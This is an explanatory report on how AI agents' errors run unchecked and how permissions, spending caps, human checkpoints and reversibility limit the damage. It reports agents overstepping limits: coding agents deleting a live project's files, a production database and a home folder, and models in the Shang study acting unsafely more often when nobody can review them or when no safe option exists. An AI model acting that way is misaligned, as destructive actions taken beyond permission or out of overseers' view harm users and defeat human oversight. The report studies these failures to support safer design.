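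They also counted only cases where the agent deliberately worked towards a harmful result, typically after misreading what the user wanted. This excludes simple blunders, such as clicking "Delete" when aiming for "Save", so the rates are weak evidence about agents that understand the request but carry it out badly.

### What narrower authority costs

One remedy is to give each agent only the access its task requires, but people often don't know in advance what that will be. Anthropic describes sandboxing, which confines an agent to an isolated part of the computer, as safe but laborious. Somebody has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. An agent that often lacks the permissions it needs may also be of little use when nobody is there to grant them.

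Asking people to approve an agent's actions appears to slow their work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, among the company's business customers, developers who let software approve most of the agent's actions submitted about 25% more code changes. Anthropic sells the product, and the developers who adopted this mode may have been more productive anyway, so the true slowdown could be smaller.

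Al Hasan and Biswas recommend adjusting permissions to the task, with stricter limits for bug fixing and configuration. But an agent needs write access to do these tasks, so restricting where it may write is more workable. Claude Code's automatic mode, for instance, lets the agent edit files inside the project folder freely, because developers can review those edits afterwards, but it checks most commands that could affect anything else.

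A separate test environment lets an agent experiment without endangering customers' data, provided the agent's credentials don't also work in the live environment. PocketOS had separate environments, but the token worked in both. Keeping two environments also means maintaining two versions of the system, and some faults appear only with real data or traffic. Railway lets administrators close the live environment to other team members, who can then no longer see its logs or settings. An agent with the same restriction could not delete live data, but it would have trouble finding out why the live site was failing.

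Some developers accept the delay of checking an agent's work only where mistakes would be serious. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a developer who normally lets the agent proceed on its own but checks each tool call by hand when it is working on live infrastructure.

Spending caps are simpler, since they limit the loss even if nobody predicted the error. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a developer who asked an agent to set up cloud services for a small development dataset. The agent chose a database costing $375 a month for 35 megabytes of data and duplicated other services. The developer noticed six months later, when a $2,400 bill arrived for something that should have cost about $30. At $375 a month, a hard cap of $50 would have stopped the database after about four days.

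The same cap would also cut off a legitimate service when demand rises. A warning message avoids that, but it works only if someone reads it. In the payments example, the $50,000 account limited the loss. But the agent pays out $10,000 a minute even when every payment is correct, so the account would be empty after five minutes and someone would have to keep refilling it. A spending cap also doesn't protect data, since an agent can delete a database without spending money.

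## Speed and human checkpoints: how long an error runs before someone stops it

Limits on authority determine the most that a failing agent can damage. When a fault persists, how close the damage comes to that maximum depends on the stopping time, which has four parts:

T = t_notice + t_understand + t_decide + t_halt

To stop an error, someone has to notice it, understand it well enough to choose a response, and decide to act, and then the halt has to take effect. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control as a similar loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, and each step can fail separately. Information may arrive late or in too little detail, the people in charge may hesitate or stick rigidly to a plan, and an intervention may come at the wrong moment or in the wrong place.

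A stop command may not work at once, though people tend to assume it does. The CyberSec Guru, a little-known security site, reports a case in which a coding agent's script was deleting a user's files in the background. The agent eventually noticed and tried to kill the process, but the deletion ran for four minutes in all.

An operator can sometimes save time by halting the system first and looking for the cause later. This removes t_understand from the sum, but the operator will also halt the system for some false alarms, so the approach suits systems that can stop safely. Pausing a program that sorts invoices does little harm, while stopping a car abruptly on a motorway can cause a crash.

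### What each kind of check can catch

A person can check an agent's work before it acts, while it works or afterwards. Only approval beforehand can prevent an error from doing any harm. It works for errors that are visible in the proposed action, such as a payment to the wrong supplier, but often misses errors that depend on facts the reviewer doesn't have. A reviewer at PocketOS might have approved the destructive command if the agent had said it would delete a test volume, as the agent had wrongly guessed.

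Monitoring during the work can reveal patterns that no single action shows. For example, each of a thousand small payments may look correct even though the total is absurd. But monitoring does little to stop a single destructive command, which may finish before anyone reads it.

Review afterwards cannot prevent the first loss, but it can end an error that would otherwise continue, as when the developer in Al Hasan and Biswas's data learned from a bill after six months that a database was oversized. It also leaves time for slow, thorough checks, such as matching every payment to an invoice, and can prompt people to start repairs while they are still possible.

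### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a software fault at Knight Capital, a US brokerage firm, ran for about 45 minutes and cost the company more than $460 million. The US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated, and Knight settled without admitting or denying its findings. The trading software followed rules written by programmers and was not AI, but the case shows what happens when a system acts much faster than the people responsible for it can respond.

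The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to a program called SMARS, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Knight was adding code for a new trading scheme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a switch that had once activated Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

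Knight began installing the new code in stages on SMARS's eight servers on 27 July 2012, but a technician missed one. When the market opened on 1 August, orders with the switch turned on reached that server and started the old function. The function no longer had its counter, so it kept sending orders to the market no matter how many had already been filled.

Only 212 customer orders set off the fault, but they led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. The eventual loss works out at about $10 million for each minute the fault ran. (This is only an average, since the loss depended on prices as well as on time.)

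Knight had several chances to prevent the fault or stop it sooner.

| When | What could have stopped the fault | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| From 27 July, during installation | A second technician checking the servers | Knight had no written procedure that required this, and nobody did it |
| 8:01 to 9:30 on 1 August, before the market opened | 97 automatic emails that named SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled" | Staff did not usually read such messages, and nobody acted on them |
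| From 9:30 | A tool for monitoring the firm's positions | Senior staff saw large positions building up, but the tool raised no alarm and could not block orders |
| During the 45 minutes | Disconnecting SMARS from the market | Staff had no guidance on when to do this, and looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading |

Once the market was open, senior staff saw the positions almost immediately but took much longer to understand them. The positions were building up in an account that also held positions from other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where they came from. The monitoring tool did not display the account's limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

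Staff then misdiagnosed the problem and, trying to stop it sooner, removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers began to run Power Peg too, which increased the number of wrong orders per minute.

An automatic stop could have acted far sooner. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a working limit might have stopped the orders within about a second. But a false alarm would have interrupted legitimate business on SMARS, which handled about 1% of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC also concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event.

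A broader review after an earlier mistake might also have helped. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend test. Knight corrected that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send wrong orders.

The fault, a missing counter, was very simple. An employee entering the duplicate orders by hand would have placed perhaps a few hundred in 45 minutes. The software had no unintended goal and no skill at pursuing one, so the loss was large because the software worked fast, it had access to the market, and nothing stopped it sooner.

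### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

An AI agent can do similar damage to an individual's work. In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared, but TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes it. The story rests on the developer's own account, and Antipov (2026) noted in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* that nobody had independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

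The developer was repairing software that analyses historical stock-options data and wanted the agent to test its corrections on copies, without touching the live files. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the first ten of eleven repair tasks went smoothly. The eleventh was to rebuild a test copy called the mirror. The agent found that the existing script could not update the mirror in place, so it wrote its own script to delete the old copy first.

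The mirror contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead somewhere else on the disk, in this case to the live project. The script followed them and deleted the files it found there, as well as the project's local version history. It removed 55,550 files in total, about 540 a second, and only 7,332 of them belonged to the old mirror. The agent recognised the mistake and told the developer, "Craig, stop and read this. I broke something", but the script had already finished.

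Even someone watching the screen would have had less than two minutes to notice, understand and stop the deletion. If the files were deleted at a steady rate, stopping it after one minute would have saved fewer than half of them.

Requiring approval beforehand would have had a better chance of stopping the error, since the task wasn't urgent. But the script had a legitimate purpose, and a reviewer could easily have read it without thinking of the junctions. A trial run that listed the files without deleting them would have been more likely to expose the problem, because the list would have been more than seven times as long as expected.

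Automatic checks may also help with errors this fast. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of reports that the company's coding agent, Codex, had deleted users' files. Sottiaux wrote that this most commonly happened when users gave the agent full access and ran it without a sandbox or automatic review. In these cases the agent tried to redefine the user's home folder as a temporary one, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. Sottiaux does not say how many people use Codex this way without trouble, so we cannot tell from the statement how much those protections reduce the risk.

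### When there is time to approve

Whether a person can approve an action at all depends on a simple ratio:

R = W ÷ t_review

W is the decision window, the time an action can wait before the delay does harm or defeats the action's purpose. t_review is the time a competent person needs to examine the action properly, and R is W divided by t_review. If R is less than 1, nobody can review the action properly in time, so any approval is a formality. If R is above 1, review is possible, but the reviewer must also be available and know what to look for.

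The deletion script could have waited for hours, and reading it might have taken five minutes, so R was far above 1. For each of Knight's orders, R was close to zero. But Knight took several days to install its new code, long enough for a second technician to have compared the eight servers. A firm that cannot approve each action can often still approve the program that takes them, or the limits it runs within.

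Volume matters as well as urgency. The payments agent from the earlier example leaves one reviewer six seconds for each payment. If a proper check takes a minute, R is 0.1, and the company needs ten reviewers or a rule for deciding which payments to check.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes five criteria for deciding how independently a system may act in computer security: time-criticality, consequence, reversibility, verifiability and exposure to attackers. Some security decisions, such as cutting off a computer that is sending out stolen data, cannot wait for a person. For these, Ghanem recommends an "action envelope", in which an accountable person decides in advance which fast actions the system may take and within what bounds, and people audit the results later. Actions outside the envelope must wait for approval, and if they cannot wait, the system may not take them.

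The envelope lets people make the decision when they have time to think. But an error in the envelope will repeat at machine speed, so Ghanem requires the actions inside it to be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate.

### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) gives unusually detailed figures on how people use these checks. It analyzes millions of interactions, some with Claude Code and some with agents that customers built on Anthropic's models.

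Among the customers' agents, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some form of human involvement. The figure fell to 67% on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler.

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

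These figures could mean that checking weakens as people get used to an agent. They approve fewer actions individually, and they are least involved in complex work, where errors may be hardest to spot. The 99.9th-percentile turn lasted more than 45 minutes in January 2026, up from under 25 minutes about three months earlier. Knight's fault did its damage in no more than 45 minutes. The typical turn remained at about 45 seconds.

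Anthropic favours a different reading, in which experienced users move from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary. New users have less need to interrupt because they have already approved each action. Approving every step also becomes impractical when a complex task has hundreds of them, so less involvement doesn't necessarily mean that people care less.

The rise in interruptions is only modest evidence for active monitoring. When Anthropic classified the reasons for interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, the user had received enough help or wanted to take the next step personally. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would need more interruptions even if users watched no more closely. Most importantly, the study did not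 measure how many errors the agents made or what share of them people caught, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

Both could be partly true. But even if people are monitoring well, they have replaced a check that can prevent an error with one that can only limit it. That is often reasonable in programming, where developers can test and compare code before releasing it. Anthropic also estimated that only 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible. Monitoring is a poor way to handle those few calls, because an interruption would come too late.

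The study is also limited to Anthropic's models, and it relied on Claude to classify the interactions. In manual checks, Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the 87% and 67% are upper bounds on the human involvement it could see. Some customers may have reviewed the work where Anthropic couldn't see it. Claude Code also required manual approval by default, so part of the rise in automatic approval reflects people changing a setting, and those who stayed for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. The figures predate Anthropic's decision to make automatic mode the default.

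Anthropic argues against laws that would require people to approve every action, because this could create friction without making agents safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Still, there is good evidence that human approval can fail to provide much protection.

### Why a person in the loop may catch little

A reviewer who approves hundreds of harmless requests will soon find it hard to read each one carefully, a problem known as approval fatigue. If someone handles 100 requests a day and one in 500 is dangerous, a dangerous request will arrive about once a week, and it will probably look much like the others. As the agent becomes more reliable, the reviewer gets less practice at recognising its mistakes.

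Automation bias is a related tendency to accept what an automated system reports, even when there is reason to doubt it. Ghanem cites research by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that it affects experts as well as novices and that training does little to remove it. He argues that two pressures then push people out of the process altogether. People stop checking properly because the system is usually right, and their organisation removes the approval step because it slows the work down.

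The operator of the Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado had the authority to prevent the launch but no reason to question what the screen showed. Less than two weeks later, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged it a false alarm and reported a malfunction. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he knew the warning system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

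Petrov had grounds to overrule the system he was checking because he had information from outside it. But we can't tell from two famous kinds of incident how often people get such decisions right. An officer who distrusted every warning would have made the same choice that night, but his distrust would have been disastrous in a real attack.

A reviewer who relies on the agent's own report loses that independence. If the agent has misread a spreadsheet, its summary will probably contain the same misreading, and the reviewer may find that everything agrees. Ghanem expresses the problem mathematically, using a model that Eckhardt and Lee developed for software. Let b(x) be the probability that the agent makes an error in situation x, and t(x) the probability that the reviewer misses it. Across all situations, the probability that an error occurs and gets past the reviewer is

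P_escape = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

E means the average. The covariance, Cov(b, t), is positive when the reviewer tends to miss errors in the same situations where the agent tends to make them. People often just multiply the two average rates, which leaves out this term.

Suppose that 90% of cases are routine. In these, the agent errs 1% of the time and the reviewer misses 10% of errors. In the other 10%, which are hard, the agent errs half the time and the reviewer misses 90% of errors. Averaged over all cases, the agent's error rate is 5.9% and the reviewer's miss rate is 18%. An error goes undetected in 4.6% of cases, whereas multiplying the two averages would give only about 1.1%. The reviewer would catch 82% of errors that a manager planted at random as a test, but only 22% of the errors the agent actually makes.

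Ghanem defines the coincident-failure ratio as the actual rate divided by the predicted rate. It is 1 when the agent's errors and the reviewer's misses are independent, and about 4.3 in this example. An organisation can estimate it by comparing how often reviewers miss the agent's errors with how often they miss errors from other sources.

Few studies directly measure how often people catch agents' errors. In one of the closest, which Ghanem describes, Perry and colleagues gave people an AI assistant for writing code. They wrote less secure code than people without one, yet were more likely to believe their code was secure. The study looked at people working with an assistant rather than reviewers approving an agent's actions, so it supports the worry about independence but doesn't give a catch rate.

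*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) gives a hint of how hard it can be to judge whether an action is safe, even without time pressure. Three people separately judged 84 proposed actions and agreed with one another about 89% of the time. The sample deliberately included actions on which the study's AI judges had disagreed, so it was probably harder than average. Agreement between people also does not show that they were right.

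Some changes to the review process appear to help. Ghanem cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied less on a machine's answer when they had to form their own judgement before seeing it. People also stay more alert when a system's reliability varies, which is a reason to plant occasional errors for reviewers to find. Both measures take time, so a company is more likely to keep them if it asks for approval only where an error would be serious.

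### Agents that stop themselves

An agent can also act as its own checkpoint by pausing to ask before it acts, which could be faster than any human intervention. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. Asking more often on hard tasks is a good sign, but Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

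Developers may unintentionally discourage such pauses. *Designing for Doubt* uses the term "compliance bias" for the incentive to proceed without the necessary information or permission. Most tests of agents reward only completed tasks, so an agent that guesses a missing detail correctly scores as well as one that checked it. Some tests of web agents give zero both to an agent that declines to act and to one that leaks a user's credit card details.

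*Designing for Doubt* proposes that an agent should pause in three situations:

- It lacks information that the action requires. If a user writes "give Sarah a bonus", the agent needs to know which Sarah, how much and why.
- It cannot confirm something the action depends on, such as whether a previous step worked. The agent should make one limited check and ask a person if that fails.
- The action would make a serious commitment or change that the user has not explicitly approved.

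In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios and seven families of models, enforcing such pauses while the agent was running blocked between 87.5% and 91% of hazardous actions. Usability on authorised tasks ranged from 75% to 92%, so the checks also got in the way of some legitimate work. They also depend on someone foreseeing what needs checking. A rule requiring confirmation of every folder's true location would have protected the 48,000 files, but a general instruction to be careful might not have.

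If agents became more cautious as the stakes rose, they could compensate for weaker human supervision. Shang and colleagues tested this with 157 records of agents in which risks arose without any attacker. They cut each record off at a critical point and asked a model to write the next thought and action. They varied one feature of the situation at a time, such as how many people the action would affect, whether anyone could stop it or whether it was reversible. This produced 1,249 test cases, which they gave to 20 models. Three AI models judged by majority vote whether each action was safe.

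The leading models in the test acted unsafely in 5% to 7% of cases where there was a safe way to do what the user wanted. This rose to 27% to 40% when no safe way existed and the agent needed to ask, refuse or suggest something else. In those cases, the general-purpose open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, acted unsafely 58% to 83% of the time.

In a comparison of nine models, higher stakes did not reliably make them more careful. The researchers took cases where a model had acted safely and changed the situation. When more people or things were affected, 14 of 78 safe responses became unsafe. When no one could check the action before it took effect, 45 of 86 did. Models differed widely, from 2 of 10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 8 of 9 for Qwen3 32B, although the numbers for each model are small.

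In one case, a user wanted to send an outside marketing agency a file of customers' names, email addresses and phone numbers, and asked the agent to check it for sensitive data first. Eight of the nine models responded safely, for example by asking the user to confirm. All nine shared the file in the changed version, where the user had approved the sharing in advance, had described the file as standard marketing contact information and was no longer available.

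Besides being absent, the user in this example gave permission and described the data as harmless. Some of the models may have been responding to that rather than to the user's absence, so the 45 changed responses are weaker evidence about oversight alone than the headline figure suggests. Some responses might also have changed by chance, since the comparison counted only those that began as safe.

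In 77% of the unsafe responses to greater scale or reduced oversight, the model did not treat the risk as a reason for concern in its written reasoning. In another 22%, it named the risk and went ahead anyway. The AI judges also made mistakes. In a validation sample, a larger panel of five AI judges agreed with the human verdict on safety about 79% of the time.

Shang and colleagues tested only the next decision, so an agent that took one unsafe step might still have stopped before doing serious harm. The models they tested are also several releases old, and newer ones may take fewer unsafe steps. But if the pattern holds in real use, a company that removes human approval could have an agent that makes more errors and nobody to catch them beforehand. The loss formulas would then underestimate the damage, because they treat the error rate and the catch rate as independent.

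## Reversibility: what can be restored, by whom and for how long

When neither a person nor the agent stops an error in time, the loss depends on how much of the damage someone can repair afterwards. In the loss formula, the repairable share is a fixed number, v, which was 80% in the payments example. In practice, v depends on what records exist, who may use them, and how much time has passed.

### Restoring and compensating

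Exact restoration brings back the state that existed before an action and leaves no other trace of it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for it:

- There is a complete record of the earlier state, such as a version history or a copy made before the action.
- Whoever took the action can already write that state back without another person's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

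Restoring deleted data takes both a surviving copy and permission to put it back. A log may preserve every deleted value when neither the agent nor its user has permission to restore them. PocketOS's data survived in its hosting company's disaster backups, but only the hosting company could restore it.

Compensation is a further action that leads to a state people accept as roughly equivalent to the original. If an agent charges a customer twice, a refund returns the money. But if the second charge emptied the customer's account and a rent payment then failed, the refund doesn't undo the bank's fee or the argument with the landlord. Waghmare and Sufi therefore count an action as compensable only if the cost of putting it right is limited and knowable, which the ability to issue a refund doesn't establish.

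Neither deletion nor replacement can undo a disclosure. Deleting a message removes a copy of it, but people who have read it still know what it said. A company can replace a leaked password, but it cannot take back what someone copied while the old one still worked. If an agent leaks a patient's diagnosis, the diagnosis cannot be changed the way a password can.

An agent's context, the text it works from, is much easier to restore than the world it acts on. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course partway through a task, points out that an operator can always roll back the context by cutting off the latest part. The agent's effects on the outside world may remain. Rolling back only the context can cause new errors, because an agent that no longer has a record of sending a payment may send it again.

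### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi turned these distinctions into five classes, each with a suggested rule for how independently an agent may act. Most examples below involve Git, which records versions of a project's files, or SQLite, a small database program.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside the agent | Reading rows from a database | Act freely |
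| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded state that no outsider has seen change | Saving a new version of a project in Git | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action with a limited cost | Creating a database table, which someone can delete again | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person's help, an outside process or unlimited effort | Clearing the changes a developer has selected for the next Git version | Ask every time |
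| R4, irreversible | No remedy exists | Sending a message to an outsider, or overwriting database rows without a copy | Never act without a person's authorisation |

They then assigned provisional classes to 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. MCP is a common standard for connecting agents to other software, and an MCP server offers an agent the tools for one service, such as Git or a payment company. They classed 333 tools (62.1%) as R0, meaning they have no effect. Of the other 203, 115 (21.5% of all the tools) were R4, whose effects are irreversible, and only 31 were R1, whose effects are exactly restorable.

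The count probably overstates how often the tools do irreversible things, because a tool's basic class reflects the broadest effect it can have. The SQLite tool for changing rows is R4 because each change takes effect immediately and the tool keeps no copy of the old values. A company that saves those values first can often reverse the change. Under the classification, an organisation can therefore lower the class of an action by confirming beforehand that it has a usable copy. An organisation cannot lower the class of a disclosure, because a backup does not change what people know.

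The classes also depend on judgement. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools with help from an AI system and rated 148 of them. Only 75 ratings matched the provisional ones, while 67 were higher and six were lower. The ratings matched for 58 of the 68 tools first classed at either end of the scale (R0 or R4), but for only 17 of the 80 in between. Of the 31 tools first classed as restorable, just one kept that label. The disagreements were often about whether an outsider might have seen the change and who could reverse it.

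The sample deliberately included every R1 and R2 tool, though these are rare in the full list. If each class were weighted by its share of the 536 tools, about 74% of the ratings would match. That isn't independent agreement either, because Sufi is one of the paper's two authors and mostly approved ratings the AI system had proposed. The figures are better evidence that people need to state their assumptions about recovery than that any particular label is right.

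The same action can belong to different classes of reversibility. Waghmare and Sufi closed and tried to reopen browser tabs that contained unsaved text. Text in a plain text box came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. Text in an editor with formatting was lost in all three. If the web page had saved each keystroke on the computer, Safari recovered the text box too. An agent that closes a tab may therefore do no harm or destroy an hour's writing, depending on how somebody else built the page.

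### When undoing an error erases someone else's work

Restoring an earlier state can erase work that other people have done since. To test this, Waghmare and Sufi saved a copy of a text file, let a tool edit the file, and in some cases added a later change by a colleague. They compared three ways of undoing the tool's edit. The simplest restores the saved copy. A more cautious method restores it only if nobody has changed the file since the tool's edit. The third, a three-way merge, compares the saved copy, the tool's version and the current file, and tries to remove only the tool's change.

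| Colleague's later change | Put the saved copy back | Put it back only if nothing else changed | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| In a different paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Stops and leaves the file alone | Removes the tool's edit and keeps the colleague's |
| On the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Stops and leaves the file alone | Stops and leaves the file alone |

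The same thing happened with a database. A tool created a table, a colleague added a row to it, and deleting the table also deleted the row. The database then matched its original state, so a check for only that would have reported a perfect recovery.

After a colleague saved a newer version in Git on top of an agent's mistake, the obvious way to undo the latest version removed the colleague's version from the top of the history and left the mistake in place, though the colleague's file was still on the disk. A simple check prevented this by blocking the undo unless the latest version was the agent's.

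These were small tests with artificial text, in situations that Waghmare and Sufi chose because they expected trouble. The tests show that a correct undo command can destroy later work, but not how often it does. They also didn't cover two people writing at the same moment, which would make a safe undo even harder.

An agent may also undo a mistake badly. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that, while trying to undo an error, mistook a developer's home folder for a temporary backup and wiped it. An agent's attempt to reverse its own mistake may need as much checking as the original action.

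### Few irreversible calls, but possibly most of the loss

More than a fifth of the tools in Waghmare and Sufi's list are irreversible, but Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of actual tool calls were. The estimate came from a random sample of 998,481 calls by customers' agents. Calls that appeared irreversible included sending an email to a customer.

The two figures are compatible because one counts tools and the other counts uses. Suppose an agent has ten tools, and two of them, including email, have irreversible effects. The catalogue figure is then 20%. If the agent reads and edits files 992 times and sends eight emails, the figure for uses is 0.8%. The definitions also differ. Waghmare and Sufi classified each tool by the broadest thing it could do, while Claude classified each call by what it appeared to do in context.

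The 0.8% is a rough estimate. Anthropic could not separate real work from tests, so some of the 8,000 calls may have had no real consequences. Sampling individual calls also gives extra weight to long programming jobs, in which an agent may edit files hundreds of times. Software engineering made up nearly half the sample, and programmers usually keep old versions of their files. The share could be much higher among agents that handle customers, payments or medical records.

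A share of 0.8% can also add up over a long job. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, a job with 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one:

1 − (1 − 0.008)^100 ≈ 0.55

In reality they probably cluster. Most programming jobs may have none, while an agent that answers customers' emails makes one every time it replies.

How much these calls matter depends on what mistakes cost. Let s be the share of calls that are irreversible, and assume that agents make mistakes equally often in both kinds of call. If the average unrecovered loss is L_i for an irreversible mistake and L_r for a reversible one, the irreversible calls' share of the total loss is

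s × L_i ÷ (s × L_i + (1 − s) × L_r)

With s = 0.008, irreversible calls cause half of the total loss once L_i is 124 times L_r. Anthropic did not estimate the cost of mistakes, but suppose a reversible one costs $10 in staff time and an irreversible one costs $5,000 on average. Then the irreversible 0.8% of calls cause about 80% of the loss. This ratio of 500 is plausible if the reversible mistake is a bad edit that a programmer discards and the irreversible one exposes a customer's records, but it is far too high if most irreversible calls are emails with a typo.

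Agents might also make fewer mistakes in irreversible calls, if they or their users take more care. Either way, irreversible calls are rare enough to make checking them practical. A reviewer who looked only at those calls would check about one call in 125, provided that someone could reliably identify them beforehand.

Waghmare and Sufi's classification of actions by reversibility did not reduce interruptions. When they replayed 1,209 recorded agent runs that involved no attack, it would have required a person's approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simpler rule that separated reading from writing. Their system also treated some messages as riskier if the agent had already read data, which added requests. The benchmark tasks involved banking, travel, shopping and similar services, where irreversible actions are probably more common than in programming.

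### How late detection uses up reversibility

Many actions are reversible only for a while. Suppose a company keeps a backup of its customer database from each of the past seven nights, and an agent starts overwriting correct addresses on 1 March. If someone notices on 2 March, the company can restore the last good backup and lose about a day's work. On 6 March the good backup still exists, but restoring all of it would erase five days of genuine changes, or about 1,000 changes if staff make 200 a day. By 10 March every remaining backup contains wrong addresses, and v has fallen to almost zero for the earliest errors.

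During those days other people also act on the error. The warehouse sends parcels to the wrong addresses, and another department copies the addresses into its own records. Restoring the database would not bring back the parcels or correct the copies. The longer an error lasts, the more likely someone outside the system has seen it or acted on it, and then even a perfect backup can't restore everything exactly as it was.

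Actions can also become harder or impossible to undo as time passes. A recycle bin may delete its contents after 30 days, and a bank can recall a transfer more easily before the recipient has spent the money. If a fault persists, a longer stopping time (T in the loss formula) allows more wrong actions and can also reduce the share of the damage that someone can reverse.

A backup may also have stopped working without anyone noticing. In October 2026, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 lost the finished edit of the second season of the reality series *The Challenge Sverige*. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) puts the deletion about five weeks before the planned premiere on 22 November. The newspaper Aftonbladet first reported that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to the server and that the agent had deleted the season. *TV4 skjuter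 upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) reports that TV4 at first confirmed only a technical breakdown and did not know of any AI involvement.

TV4 then investigated and concluded that a person had made the mistake and no AI was involved, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). The case is therefore poor evidence about AI agents, but it shows how recovery can fail whatever caused the deletion. The backup had failed, so nobody could restore the edited episodes. The raw footage survived, so editors could cut the whole season again, and TV4 moved the premiere to 2027. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) cites Aftonbladet's estimate that the deletion wiped out hundreds of days of work.

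Detecting an error quickly does not help if the records are incomplete. On 28 July 2026, a developer lost the live database of a personal website when an agent used it as a test database. According to Antipov, who draws on the developer's Reddit posts, the developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the database and let it run commands and fix problems on its own.

The agent was using Prisma, a tool for managing the structure of databases. Older versions of Prisma work out what a database should look like by replaying all earlier changes in a second, disposable "shadow database". *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) explains that Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking, because it is supposed to contain nothing of value. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address for the shadow database, and Prisma deleted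 all 22 tables (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1676*).

Within minutes the agent stopped, checked for damage and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. By then the live data was gone, including users, reviews, ratings and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Prisma had also begun rebuilding the database from an outdated list of changes, so two tables missing from the list disappeared completely. The backups saved only part of the data. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the rest from other sources, but had to spend time reconstructing the site.

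Madden, who writes for Prisma, argues that such cases are failures of the tools more than of the agents, and promotes a new version that needs no shadow database. That version would remove this particular danger but, as he acknowledges, an agent with the password to a live database could still connect directly and delete the data.

### Training agents to avoid dead ends

AI researchers were working on reversibility before language models could use tools. They mostly tried to train agents not to enter situations they could not leave. Krakovna and colleagues' relative reachability, which they introduced in 2018 and which Waghmare and Sufi list among the precedents for their own work, adds a penalty when an agent makes other states harder to reach:

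penalty = (1 ÷ N) × Σ max(0, B(s) − A(s))

The sum runs over all N possible states of the environment. B(s) measures how easily the agent could have reached state s from a baseline, such as the state the environment would be in if the agent had done nothing. A(s) measures how easily it can reach s from the current state. A cleaning robot that breaks a vase gets a large penalty because it can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole. The penalty for moving a chair is small, since the robot can move it back.

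The penalty discourages irreversible damage but cannot repair it. Computing it requires a list of the possible states and an estimate of how to get from one to another, which is practical in a small artificial world but not for a company's computers. The penalty can count a disclosure as a loss only if the description of each state includes what people know.

Others had the agent learn from experience what it could reverse. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) traces this line of work. In 2017 Eysenbach and colleagues trained one policy (a rule for choosing actions) to do a task and another to return to the starting point. If the agent's estimated chance of getting back fell too low, it abandoned the attempt and returned. This can keep a walking robot away from a ledge. But the estimate comes from practice, so the robot may have to fall several times before it learns where the ledge is.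 Returning to the start also doesn't repair anything the robot damaged on the way.

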